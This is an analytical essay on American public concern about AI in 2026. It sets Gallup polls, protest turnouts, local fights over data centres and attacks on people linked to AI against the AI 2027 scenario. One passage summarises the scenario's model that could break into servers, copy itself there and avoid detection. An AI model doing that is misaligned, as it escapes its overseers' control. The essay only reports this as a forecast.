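The two numbers can both be right if they describe different months. The 4% can hardly be an average for the whole year, because a level of 20% from October to December would bring the annual average to 5% even if nobody had named AI before then. It is more likely the level before the leak, when people know about AI products but not about OpenBrain's most dangerous system. If so, the forecast is that AI will be a minor concern for most of 2027, then become about five times as common an answer once newspapers report the story.

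A sample of 1,000 people makes it easier to see what these percentages mean. In a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 4% of 1,000 people, the simple formula gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. Real margins are wider because weighting makes a sample less precise. Gallup reports a margin of 4 points for results near 50% in its 1,200 interviews, whereas the simple formula gives 2.8. The last column therefore multiplies the simple margin by 1.4.

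| Share naming AI | People out of 1,000 | Simple margin of error | Margin allowing for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | ±0.6 points | ±0.9 points |
| 4% | 40 | ±1.2 points | ±1.7 points |
| 20% | 200 | ±2.5 points | ±3.5 points |

The formula is crude for a result as low as 1%, but it's good enough to show which changes matter. A rise from 1% to 4% would probably be visible in a single month's poll. The rise in the technology category between July and August 2026 could come from a handful of respondents, so it doesn't establish a trend.

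AI would not be a leading concern even at 4%. In September 2026, that share would have put it level with fuel prices, race relations and moral decline. Five problems ranked higher: the government at 30%, the cost of living at 13%, the economy in general at 11%, immigration at 10% and war in the Middle East at 7%.

The forecast's date hasn't arrived, and AI hasn't reached the capabilities the story describes for that date. If AI progresses at 75% of the story's pace, the story's January to October 2027 corresponds to August 2027 to August 2028. The 1% who named AI in 2026 therefore don't prove the forecast wrong, but AI would have to become a much more common answer within a year or two for the forecast to come true.

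### Would hacking AIs alarm people more?

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the forecast was too low. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues' summary, the host objected that they had underestimated how unhappy people would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. In the story, a model available in February 2027 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies of it can look for weaknesses at once. Its maker's safety team finds that it could probably break into servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. Even people whose jobs are safe have some reason to worry about such a model if they have a bank account.

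Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the most frightening abilities would stay secret, so the public would have little to react to. They also said it is hard to raise the percentage of people who name a problem in response to the Gallup question, even when many people worry about it. Only 1% had named climate change the month before, and they doubted that hacking AIs would cause more than four times as much concern.

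Events since then have weakened the first reply. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, writes that in 2026 AI tools are already better than the best professionals at finding critical flaws in secure software, and that leading American laboratories are holding back their most advanced models for fear of misuse. Because these models' abilities are public knowledge even though the public can't use them, secrecy can't be the main reason why so few people name AI as a concern.

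The second reply has held up better. Answers about the environment, pollution and climate change never rose above 1% in the first nine months of 2026, so the technology category has merely caught up with them. Still, reading that a model can hack is very different from losing one's savings to it. Most people have not experienced a large attack, and the objection from AI Explained could yet prove right after one.

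### Could a leak take AI to 20%?

The share of people who answer Gallup's question with climate change tends to stay steady, but the shares for some other answers change a great deal. The table compares several sudden changes with the one in AI 2027. "Economic problems" is Gallup's total for all economic answers, from inflation to taxes.

| Answer | Period | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic problems | September to October 2001 | 39% | 20% |
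| Economic problems | October 2007 to February 2009 | 22% | 86% |
| Economic problems | January to February 2010 | 57% | 72% |
| Immigration | January to February 2026 | 10% | 20% |
| War in the Middle East | February to April 2026 | Under 0.5% | 8% |
| AI, in AI 2027 | Before and after the leak | 4% | 20% |

The 15-point rise in economic problems in early 2010 is their largest in one month since at least 2001. AI 2027 has AI gaining 16 points in about the same length of time, though AI is a single subject and economic problems are a group of them. Immigration shows that a single subject can reach 20% quickly, but it started from 10%, and Americans had been naming it for years. By April, immigration was back at 11%.

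A new threat can dominate people's answers about the most important problem faster than these figures suggest. In early March 2020, 11% of Americans rated the economy as poor. By the first half of April, after the pandemic had closed much of the country, 39% did. Yet 13% named an economic problem as the most important in both months, presumably because people were naming the virus instead. Something similar probably happened in the autumn of 2001, when the share naming economic problems fell by half after the September 11 attacks.

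Those events killed thousands of people and disrupted the lives of nearly everyone else, while the leak in AI 2027 is only frightening news about what might happen. A war fought far away may be a closer comparison. Gallup finished its February 2026 poll before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, according to FOX 13's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*, so comparing it with later polls shows the war's effect fairly cleanly. The share of Americans naming war in the Middle East as the top problem rose from almost nothing to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. A war involving American forces reached only 8%, so the 20% in AI 2027 after a leaked memo looks high.

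The war's own category understates its effect. Answers about war in general rose from 1% to 5% between February and April, and answers about fuel prices rose from under 0.5% to 3%. The three categories add up to 16% in April, or less if some people gave more than one of these answers. Answers about an AI crisis could be spread across categories in the same way. One person might name AI, another job losses, and a third a government that let it happen, and only the first would count towards the 20%.

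The slowdown ending, where AI becomes the top answer with 20%, also fits poorly with Gallup's real polls. The government and poor leadership drew at least 25% in every month from March to September 2026, and when immigration reached 20% in February, it was still nine points behind the government. AI would need more than 20% to come first, unless complaints about the government became much less common during a scandal that involves the government.

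A jump to 20% is possible, but people would have to treat the leak as an emergency in their own lives. A modest scare could push AI past the forecast of 4%, a level the war in Iran passed within weeks.

### Open questions and lists

Most people give only one or two answers to an open-ended question, so an issue that is the third or fourth worry of millions will hardly show up in the results. For AP-NORC's *2026*, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans in December 2025 to name up to five issues the government should prioritise in the coming year. In response to this question, which was also open-ended, 41% mentioned healthcare and 44% immigration. In Gallup's poll that month, only 4% named healthcare as the most important problem, and 19% named immigration.

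The share of people who name the environment rises particularly sharply when a poll allows more answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 22% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans named it, while very few people do in Gallup's. This complicates the comparison between AI and climate change, because an issue can stay at 1% on Gallup's question and still matter a good deal to a large part of one party.

Giving people a list of issues changes the results even more, because they no longer have to think of the issues themselves. According to EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85% of 1,119 adults cited the economy in an October survey, 84% living costs and 64% the war with Iran. Percentages this high are typical of surveys in which people judge each issue separately. Such surveys measure whether an issue matters at all, and people can easily say that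 it does. On Gallup's question a month earlier, 7% had named war in the Middle East.

A poll can also hide concern about an issue by leaving it off the list of answers. In February 2026, the polling company Rasmussen asked likely voters what would matter most to their vote in November. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) lists the choices as the economy, immigration, national security, healthcare, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. AI was not included, so voters who cared most about it had to pick something else.

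The most useful issue lists are long and include AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters ranked AI 29th of 39 issues at the start of 2026, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. AI ranked this low even though more people in the firm's January survey were pessimistic (39%) than optimistic (18%) about its long-term effect on society.

Blue Rose's ranking may detect a change that Gallup's question misses, because an issue could climb from 39th to 29th without more people calling it the country's most important problem. This supports the AI Futures Project's suspicion, in its August 2026 grading, that it chose the wrong survey to measure how much AI matters to people. Another survey could show that the project correctly predicted the direction of public concern, but its 4% forecast was about Gallup's question and can be settled only by Gallup's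 results.

### What voters cared about in the 2026 midterms

Every poll of issues before the November 2026 elections put the economy first or close to it. Pew surveyed 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters, between 28 September and 4 October. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters also considered the future of democracy very important to their vote. At the end of October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list of priorities. Only 3% had named healthcare in answer to Gallup's open question in September, so a single pollster can get very different results on the same issue.

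AI appeared in some of the final polls but ranked low. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that respondents to an AP-NORC survey ranked the economy and living costs far ahead of AI. In a separate poll, 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community. The two results are compatible, because people can strongly oppose a local data centre without considering AI a priority for Congress.

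Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that 44% of voters saw their vote as a vote against Donald Trump. When so many people use an election to judge the president, even an issue they feel strongly about can have little effect on the result.

For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose in April the three issues they thought would be most important to voters in November. Of these staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and 6% chose AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Their expectation that AI would matter little was a reasonable reading of the polls, but it would also give the members of Congress they work for little reason to campaign on AI.

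### Will AI decide the 2028 election?

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He admits this will seem absurd to most Americans, since AI played no part in the 2024 election and doesn't appear in Gallup's tracking poll. But he argues that the technology is moving faster than the polls. Two studies found that the abilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, he calculates, the best models in November 2028 will be 250 times as capable as those available when he was writing.

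He thinks voters will react once the disruption affects them personally. Some will lose their jobs, and he doesn't expect productivity figures to comfort them. Others will worry about hacking, engineered viruses, or the government using AI to analyse their phone locations and browsing history. He adds that Americans won't accept their armed forces falling behind in AI. Since AI is already unpopular, he expects these grievances to create enough political pressure to end the current lack of federal regulation.

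McGuire's forecast is close to AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which AI is voters' top concern by March 2028, but his doesn't depend on a leak or an intelligence explosion. His forecast is also tied to calendar dates, whereas if events move at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, AI won't become the top concern until early 2029, after the election.

The weak point in McGuire's argument is the inference from rising capability to rising concern. If abilities double every four months, models became nearly six times as capable between November 2025 and September 2026, while Gallup's technology category never rose above 1%. His forecast depends on people ignoring AI until it affects them and then reacting strongly. That is possible, and it happened quickly in the pandemic, but a steady rise in capability isn't enough to predict when people will react.

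AI would probably need at least 25% of responses to become the top answer in Gallup's poll, because complaints about the government never fell below that share between March and September 2026. To rise from 1% to 25% by November 2028, AI's share would have to double about every five and a half months. Economic worries grew by far more points than that in the sixteen months to February 2009, so the rise would not be unprecedented, but it would need something on the scale of a financial crisis.

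McGuire could also be right that AI will decide the election, even if only a few per cent of Americans name it in polls as the country's most important problem. After the financial crash of 2008, people told Gallup that the top problem was the economy, whatever they thought of the banks. If AI puts millions of people out of work before November 2028, many of them may again name the economy or unemployment. A surveillance scandal might lead more people to name the government.

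## Protests, local opposition and violence

In AI 2027, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. No protest against AI had reached that size, in Washington or anywhere else, by 5 December 2026. The largest known march, in London in November, drew about 1,000 people, and the largest Washington crowd with a published count was about 100. Hundreds of American groups are also fighting the construction of data centres near their homes, quite often successfully, but this kind of opposition plays almost no part in the scenario.

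### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful models, has organised many of the protests about the dangers of advanced AI. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI lists 14 protests that year, including one at Bletchley Park during the first AI Safety Summit, though others officially ran two of them. *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported that the protests had spread to thirteen countries by May 2024, but the crowds were still tiny.

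Other activists tried to make up for small numbers with more drastic methods. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants the government to shut OpenAI down, blocked the company's doors, and police arrested several of them. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted the company to promise to pause if its competitors did too, and has since helped organise marches with the same demand.

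AI protests first drew hundreds of people in 2026. On 28 February, people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300, while Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gives the organisers' figure of up to 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer remembered thousands. Because estimates of one march differ this much, any future claim of 10,000 marchers will need an independent count.

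The table lists the main protests with at least a rough description of turnout, and a few others that show how far the movement has spread.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | PauseAI | Halt to new models | 2 |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | Pause | No total |
| September 2025 | San Francisco and London | Individual hunger strikers | Stop or pause development | At least 3 |
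| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | Company heads to back a pause | 300–500 |
| 3 March 2026 | San Francisco | QuitGPT | No AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons | About 36 |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause if competitors pause | About 200 |
| April 2026 | Washington | Third Act | Moratorium on data centres | About 100 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause if competitors pause | Low hundreds |
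| 18 July 2026 | 142 sites in 42 states | HumansFirst | Accountable data centre construction | No total |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Stop the race | About 24 |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 American cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | Freeze on development, federal rules | About 24 at OpenAI, no total |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | Moratorium on advanced AI | Up to 1,000 |
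| 5 December 2026 | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | State controls on AI | Hundreds |

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the figures for the last two marches. Its figure of a thousand for November may be too high, because the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı put the crowd at the same march in the hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The Washington figure comes from Third Act (2026), a campaign group whose members toured the offices of technology companies and finished outside a data centre conference.

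The San Francisco marches in March and July were larger than the autumn protests there. *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026) describes the March event, and Sloan (2026), who was in the crowd in July, describes that march in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. In the autumn, Torrez (2026) reported about two dozen people outside a large software conference in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports about as many outside OpenAI's headquarters a month later, on the day of a nationwide walkout.

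The Washington protest that AI 2027 forecasts is very unlikely to happen in the few weeks left. The forecast is ten times the size of the largest actual protest in any city and about a hundred times that of the largest in Washington. The gap is smaller relative to population. A march of 1,000 people in Britain is about 1.4 in every 100,000 residents, roughly half the share of Americans who march in the story.

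The capability clock puts the 10,000-person protest at about May 2027, but present trends would miss that date too. If the London crowds grew from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, they doubled about every five months, and at that rate a march would reach 10,000 people around April 2028. If the first crowd was 500, the date moves to spring 2029. Two marches are too few to establish a reliable trend, and a single frightening event could change it within a week.

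Real marchers also have different reasons from those in AI 2027, where people protest because they fear for their jobs. Most of their marches demanded a pause in AI development, and others concerned weapons or data centres. Few have so far focused on job losses, although polls show that people fear them. Platformer heard protesters outside OpenAI mention job losses, but also surveillance, education, billionaires, the environment and human extinction. Most of these protesters used AI regularly.

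### Why dislike of AI rarely becomes a march

Sloan passed a baseball stadium during the July march and guessed that most of the fans inside agreed more with the protesters than with the AI companies. Given the polls, that may well be right, but the fans stayed at the game. Sociologists have studied how such sympathisers differ from the people who march.

In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema followed the campaign for a 1983 demonstration in The Hague against nuclear missiles. They surveyed people in one Dutch community before and after the demonstration and found that the campaign lost people at four successive steps. The proportions below are rounded.

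| Step | Share of the previous group | Share of all residents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the cause | Three-quarters | 75% |
| Heard an appeal to take part | Three-quarters | 56% |
| Wanted to go | One-sixth | 9% |
| Went | One-third | 3% |

About 550,000 people, nearly 4% of the Dutch population, demonstrated in The Hague. The campaign against the missiles was unusually successful, but most people who agreed with it stayed at home. Persuading more residents to oppose the missiles could have increased turnout by a third at most, because three-quarters already opposed them. Most of the supporters who stayed at home had heard about the demonstration but had not decided to attend.

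Slightly more than half of American adults, or roughly 140 million people, are more concerned than excited about AI, and a march of 10,000 would need only one in 14,000 of them. Wider public concern would hardly help organisers, who mainly need ways to reach people who are already worried and reasons for them to give up a Saturday.

Americans were willing to protest in 2026. On 28 March, a week after about 200 people marched against AI in San Francisco, the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration brought out millions across the country, according to American University's *No Kings 3 Turns Out Locals from Across the DMV*. Those protests could draw on large existing networks and a president whom many people thought about every day. Protests against AI have lacked both, although unions did organise the Hollywood strikes of 2023, which were partly about AI. The founders of Irreplaceable,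 which organised the October walkout, include leaders of national unions and civil rights organisations, but the group had existed for only about two months.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a large group can fail to act even when all its members want the same thing. If a global pause on AI would protect everyone, each person gets the benefit whether or not they march, and one more marcher hardly changes the chance of success. Smaller groups find it easier to organise because each member has more at stake. Olson's argument can't explain why anyone attends a large protest, but it fits the fact that campaigns against a particular building are easier to organise than protests about AI in general.

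It is also unclear who could grant marchers a pause. Stop the AI Race asks the chief executive of every major AI company to commit to pausing if all the others credibly do so. Sloan joined because this demand was so clear and could conceivably succeed. But a company can agree to it without changing anything, because its competitors may never stop. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had already published a statement expecting the company to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is very similar to what the marchers wanted, but the statement doesn't require anyone to stop a training run.

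### The fight over data centres

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion by late 2025 on a network of data centres that uses two gigawatts of power, and it at least doubles the network in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too poorly informed to stop the company. They don't discuss county boards, which often decide what a company can build on a piece of land.

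#### Bills, water, land and noise

Many residents worry most about electricity bills. When a data centre needs new power lines or generators, the utility that builds them recovers the cost from its customers. If the data centre pays less than the cost it causes, households and other businesses pay the rest. "It doesn't go to the developer," one resident complained in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). The New Republic reports that forecasters expect residential rates in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, to rise by up to 25% by 2030. New data centres may not account for all of that increase.

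Water causes at least as much anger, often with less reason. A proposed data centre in California's Imperial County could use 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, about as much as 2,400 average American households. The local irrigation district is entitled to nearly 4,000 times that amount, around 3.1 million acre-feet a year, mostly for farming. Platformer notes that common estimates of AI's water use are sometimes too high by orders of magnitude, while concern about its electricity use is justified. Water use can still be a serious local problem where a small town's wells supply the site.

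The other complaints resemble those about airports and warehouses. A large data centre may cover hundreds of acres of farmland or woods, and its cooling fans run day and night. Once built, it employs few people for its size.

These burdens often come without warning. The sociologist Edward Walsh called them "suddenly imposed grievances" in a 1981 study of protest after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident brought people with little previous interest in activism into local campaigns. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of HumansFirst, gave a similar account of data centres, telling Reuters that people "just woke up one day" and learned that someone planned to build one nearby (*Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, 2026).

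#### An issue that crosses party lines

Kremer was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009, and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), she accuses Washington politicians of serving "big AI billionaires" and ignoring their own voters. Her day of protest on 18 July had 18 events in Republican Texas, more than in any other state, followed by 11 in Georgia and eight in Democratic California. A left-leaning activist led the California event in Imperial County.

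Most of these protests seem to have been small. About 12 people came in Atlanta, about 12 in Tyler, Texas, and 50 in Imperial County, where the temperature was above 100°F. Organisers in several places told Reuters that turnout was lower than they had expected. The 142 events would have needed an average of about 70 people to match the 10,000 at AI 2027's single march, so even a nationwide day of action on one of AI's least popular features may have drawn fewer people.

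In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Americans approved of the pace of data centre construction, and only 14% would support a data centre in their own community for technology companies' AI projects. Opponents don't agree on a remedy, but people who disagree about national policy can still vote down the same project at a planning meeting. Third Act wants a moratorium on new data centres, while Kremer and some other organisers reject moratoria and ask for openness, environmental protection, well-paid jobs and a way to punish developers who break promises.

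Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Some evidence supports this. The woman who organised the Tyler protest was alarmed by "unregulated AI", and Kremer's announcement mentioned dangerous systems inside the buildings. But local objections matter too, and people have long fought power stations, quarries and landfills for similar reasons. Dislike of AI probably strengthens opposition to data centres, but a quiet data centre that lowered everyone's electricity bill would surely face less opposition.

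#### How many projects the opposition has stopped

Two organisations publish most of the figures for data centre projects, and they count different things. Heatmap Pro, a research service connected to the climate news site Heatmap, counts cancellations that follow local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. The table uses Heatmap Pro's numbers as reported by Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and its earlier work.

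| Period | Cancelled (Heatmap Pro) | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | – | – |
| 2025 | At least 25 | At least 48 | 4.7 gigawatts cancelled; $152–156 billion blocked or delayed |
| January to March 2026 | – | At least 75 | About $130 billion blocked or delayed |

The two figures for the value of projects in 2025 come from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and from Fortune (2026), which also gives the number of projects. Fortune reports that developers cancelled more than 20 projects in the first quarter of 2026. If those were all among the 75 on Data Center Watch's list, about seven in ten projects on the list were delayed or blocked but not cancelled. It would therefore be wrong to describe the whole $130 billion as "stopped".

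Data Center Watch's numbers rose partly because opponents began targeting smaller projects. The average project value fell from about $3.2 billion in 2025 to $1.7 billion in early 2026. Data Center Watch (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in three months, from 396 to 833, in 49 states. Some of that increase may come from better searching. Data Center Watch also has some reason to look hard for opposition, because it sells versions of its reports to people worried about that risk.

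Still, the upward trend is hard to doubt, since Heatmap's narrower count rose fourfold. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025, so about one in four contested projects was cancelled that year. Some of the others still awaited a decision.

#### Moratoria, and ways around them

Some places have temporarily stopped approving data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the city's wells. By July 2026, New York had adopted a statewide moratorium on approvals. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, though the bill still needed the governor's signature. Lawmakers in at least 12 other states proposed moratoria in 2026.

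Local opposition doesn't always stop a data centre. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. The developer had sued the local township, which settled. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a project that would have used a great deal of water. Its developer switched to a design that needed much less and continued outside the city's jurisdiction.

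Companies have also offered to pay for some of the harm. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge at the White House in March 2026 to cover the cost of new electricity generation for their data centres, but Platformer notes that it has no penalties and depends on utilities and states to enforce it. Microsoft had already promised to limit its effect on local bills and water. These promises address what residents complain about most, so they may weaken the opposition without improving opinions of AI.

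Local opposition has probably had little effect on AI progress so far. The 4.7 gigawatts of data centre capacity cancelled in 2025 is more than twice what OpenBrain's network uses in late 2025, but analysts expect American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, and developers can often build elsewhere. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to more computing power and half to better algorithms. By that estimate, opposition that slowed the growth of computing power by 10% would slow progress by about 5%, or somewhat more if researchers also had fewer chips for experiments.

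#### Why a small group can win locally

In a town of 10,000, the 50 people who fill a council chamber are 0.5% of the population. A national march would need 1.7 million people to represent the same share of Americans. Council members may know some of the 50 attendees personally, and they can refuse a permit that evening without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

However, people who attend planning meetings aren't typical of their towns. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied Massachusetts meetings about new housing for *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019). Homeowners and older residents were over-represented among speakers, and only about 15% of comments supported the housing. A campaign can defeat a project even when most residents are indifferent to it. But the polls suggest that many people who don't attend meetings also oppose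 data centres.

Reports of successful campaigns can make opposition look more common than it is. Doug McAdam and Hilary Schaffer Boudet tried to avoid this problem in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012) by studying 20 American communities where companies had proposed risky energy projects, whether or not anyone had objected. They found surprisingly little protest. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) examined 46 AI data centres that developers had cancelled, stalled or withdrawn. That sample can show what opponents in those places cared about, but not why other towns accepted similar data centres.

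### Attacks on people connected with AI

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect the same day. According to The New Republic, the suspect had written a manifesto warning of the existential threat from AI and calling for the heads of AI companies to be killed. Three days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a proposed data centre, while Gibson's eight-year-old son was there. Neither was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers". Police had made no arrests in the shooting when The New Republic published its account.

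In November 2025, before the April attacks, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group distanced itself from the threat and said it was committed to non-violence. PauseAI is also committed to non-violence. Some people on social media welcomed the April attacks, but their comments are a poor guide to what most critics of AI think, because people who are horrified have less reason to post.

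One person can carry out an attack, so an attack is much weaker evidence of public opinion than a march. Still, if more people come to hate AI companies, more of them may be willing to hurt someone. AI 2027's account of late 2026 includes a protest but no attacks. Local politicians who vote on data centres may be at particular risk, since opponents can easily find them and most have far less protection than the head of OpenAI.

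Violence could also reduce support for the protesters' cause. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, compared American counties near different kinds of Black-led protest in the 1960s. Non-violent protests increased the Democratic share of the white vote, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Those protests involved large crowds and a very different cause, but AI companies could similarly present their critics as a danger.

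### Whether the scenarios underrate unrest

Some writers expect much more unrest than AI 2027 does. Bright (2026), in *The anti-AI uprising is here*, predicts that an anti-AI backlash will soon make the recent riots in French schools look minor. Yitzi's timeline and Citrini's memo also depict larger or more disruptive protests than AI 2027 does. Protests so far give these forecasts little support, since they have been smaller than even the comparatively modest march in AI 2027.

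Something a little like the story's leak happened in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. At about the same time, news reports described AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days, according to Foot, but only two dozen came to the San Francisco protest on 17 September, and two dozen again in October. The November march in London was two or three times the size of February's, if PauseAI's figure is right, but most of the new supporters evidently did not join these protests.

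This episode suggests that warnings alone add people to a mailing list faster than they bring people to protests. It is a weaker test than the leak in AI 2027, which gives people evidence against a particular AI system. The new supporters could matter later, because PauseAI can now reach tens of thousands of people directly if something worse happens. The campaign that Klandermans and Oegema studied lost a quarter of its sympathisers because no appeal reached them.

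Mass layoffs are the most likely source of larger protests in most of the stories, but they lack some of the features that help people defeat a data centre. People who lose their jobs have a strong reason to act, and if a large employer dismisses thousands of them in one town, they also have a nearby target. But a hiring freeze leaves young applicants scattered across the country, often unaware of one another, and no planning board can forbid a company to use software. Unions could organise some of these people, though a graduate who has never found a first job usually has no union to join.

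## Why the scenarios expect leaders to press on

In AI 2027, the public dislikes OpenBrain for months before anyone in power does much about it. In the ending the authors find most plausible, even a national scandal doesn't stop the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues never set out their reasons in one place, but the story, its footnotes and their replies to critics contain six:

1. The company keeps its most powerful systems secret, so the public can't react to them.
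2. Few voters care about AI more than about other issues.
3. Leaders believe that stopping would mean losing to China.
4. Job programmes and a rising stock market buy the government time.
5. Congress and the courts move too slowly to intervene.
6. The intelligence explosion takes about a year, which is less than an election cycle.

Public hostility would have to overcome most of these obstacles to stop the company, so the argument could hold even if one or two turned out to be weak. But the obstacles aren't independent, since a single leak could end the secrecy, make voters care and frighten Congress into acting within a few weeks.

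### Secrecy

OpenBrain has two reasons to hold back its best models in 2027. It can say they are too dangerous to release, and it wants the computing power for its own research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicts that real companies would also release few models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up.

Outside inspectors don't help much in the story. OpenBrain has agreed to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it counts only release to customers as deployment. The British therefore learn nothing about the systems OpenBrain uses internally.

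A short delay hides more progress as research speeds up. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than a company whose researchers have no AI help. The table shows how much ordinary progress a three-month delay would hide at each speed, ignoring the diminishing returns they expect eventually.

| Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress | Progress hidden by a three-month delay |
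|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | 4.5 months |
| January 2027 | 3 times | 9 months |
| March 2027 | 4 times | 1 year |
| August 2027 | 25 times | About 6 years |
| September 2027 | 50 times | About 12 years |

Early in the story, people who use the public products have a slightly dated idea of what AI can do, but by September 2027 they have almost no idea. Secrecy protects the company from public opinion mainly because research accelerates so much. Without an intelligence explosion, secrecy would protect the company far less.

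In the commentary that MIRI published, Max Harms doubts that companies would hold back their best work at all. He argues that they need to release models to attract staff and investors, and that people in Silicon Valley love to talk about their successes. He also expects several companies to stay close together, so if one kept a model to itself, a competitor would soon sell something similar. In his version of 2027, models like the one OpenBrain hides in January are already an open secret that month and on sale by May. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that a lead of a few months would become a large gap in capability once AI was doing the research.

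Harms's objection weakens the overall argument less than one might expect. He doubts that most people would take AI seriously even after seeing the best models, so he rejects the secrecy and still expects the race to continue.

So far, companies have been only partly secretive, since the abilities of the restricted models that McGuire describes are public knowledge. Complete secrecy is possible under extreme conditions. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the American public learned of the atomic bomb only when the government used it, although Soviet spies had known for years. Likewise, Chinese intelligence knows far more about OpenBrain's models than American voters do. But the Manhattan Project had wartime censorship, whereas OpenBrain relies on security clearances and sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety for fear that they will talk, and someone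 talks anyway.

### Votes, China and the stock market

Low salience is currently the easiest of the six claims to defend, because only about 1% of Americans give Gallup an answer that clearly concerns AI. But that could change quickly if an ambitious politician saw votes in the issue. Leicht argues that if the president ignored public demands to regulate AI, the Democratic candidate in 2028 or a state government could take them up. Some politicians are already trying to win votes on AI. The newsletter that carried Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* also profiled Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate with an unusually detailed AI agenda.

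Candidates' cautious words about AI may not lead to much action, however. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a forum post, predicts that every candidate will sound careful about AI in the general election. Voters who want a candidate who means it would then have to choose one in the primaries, when far fewer people vote.

#### The race with China

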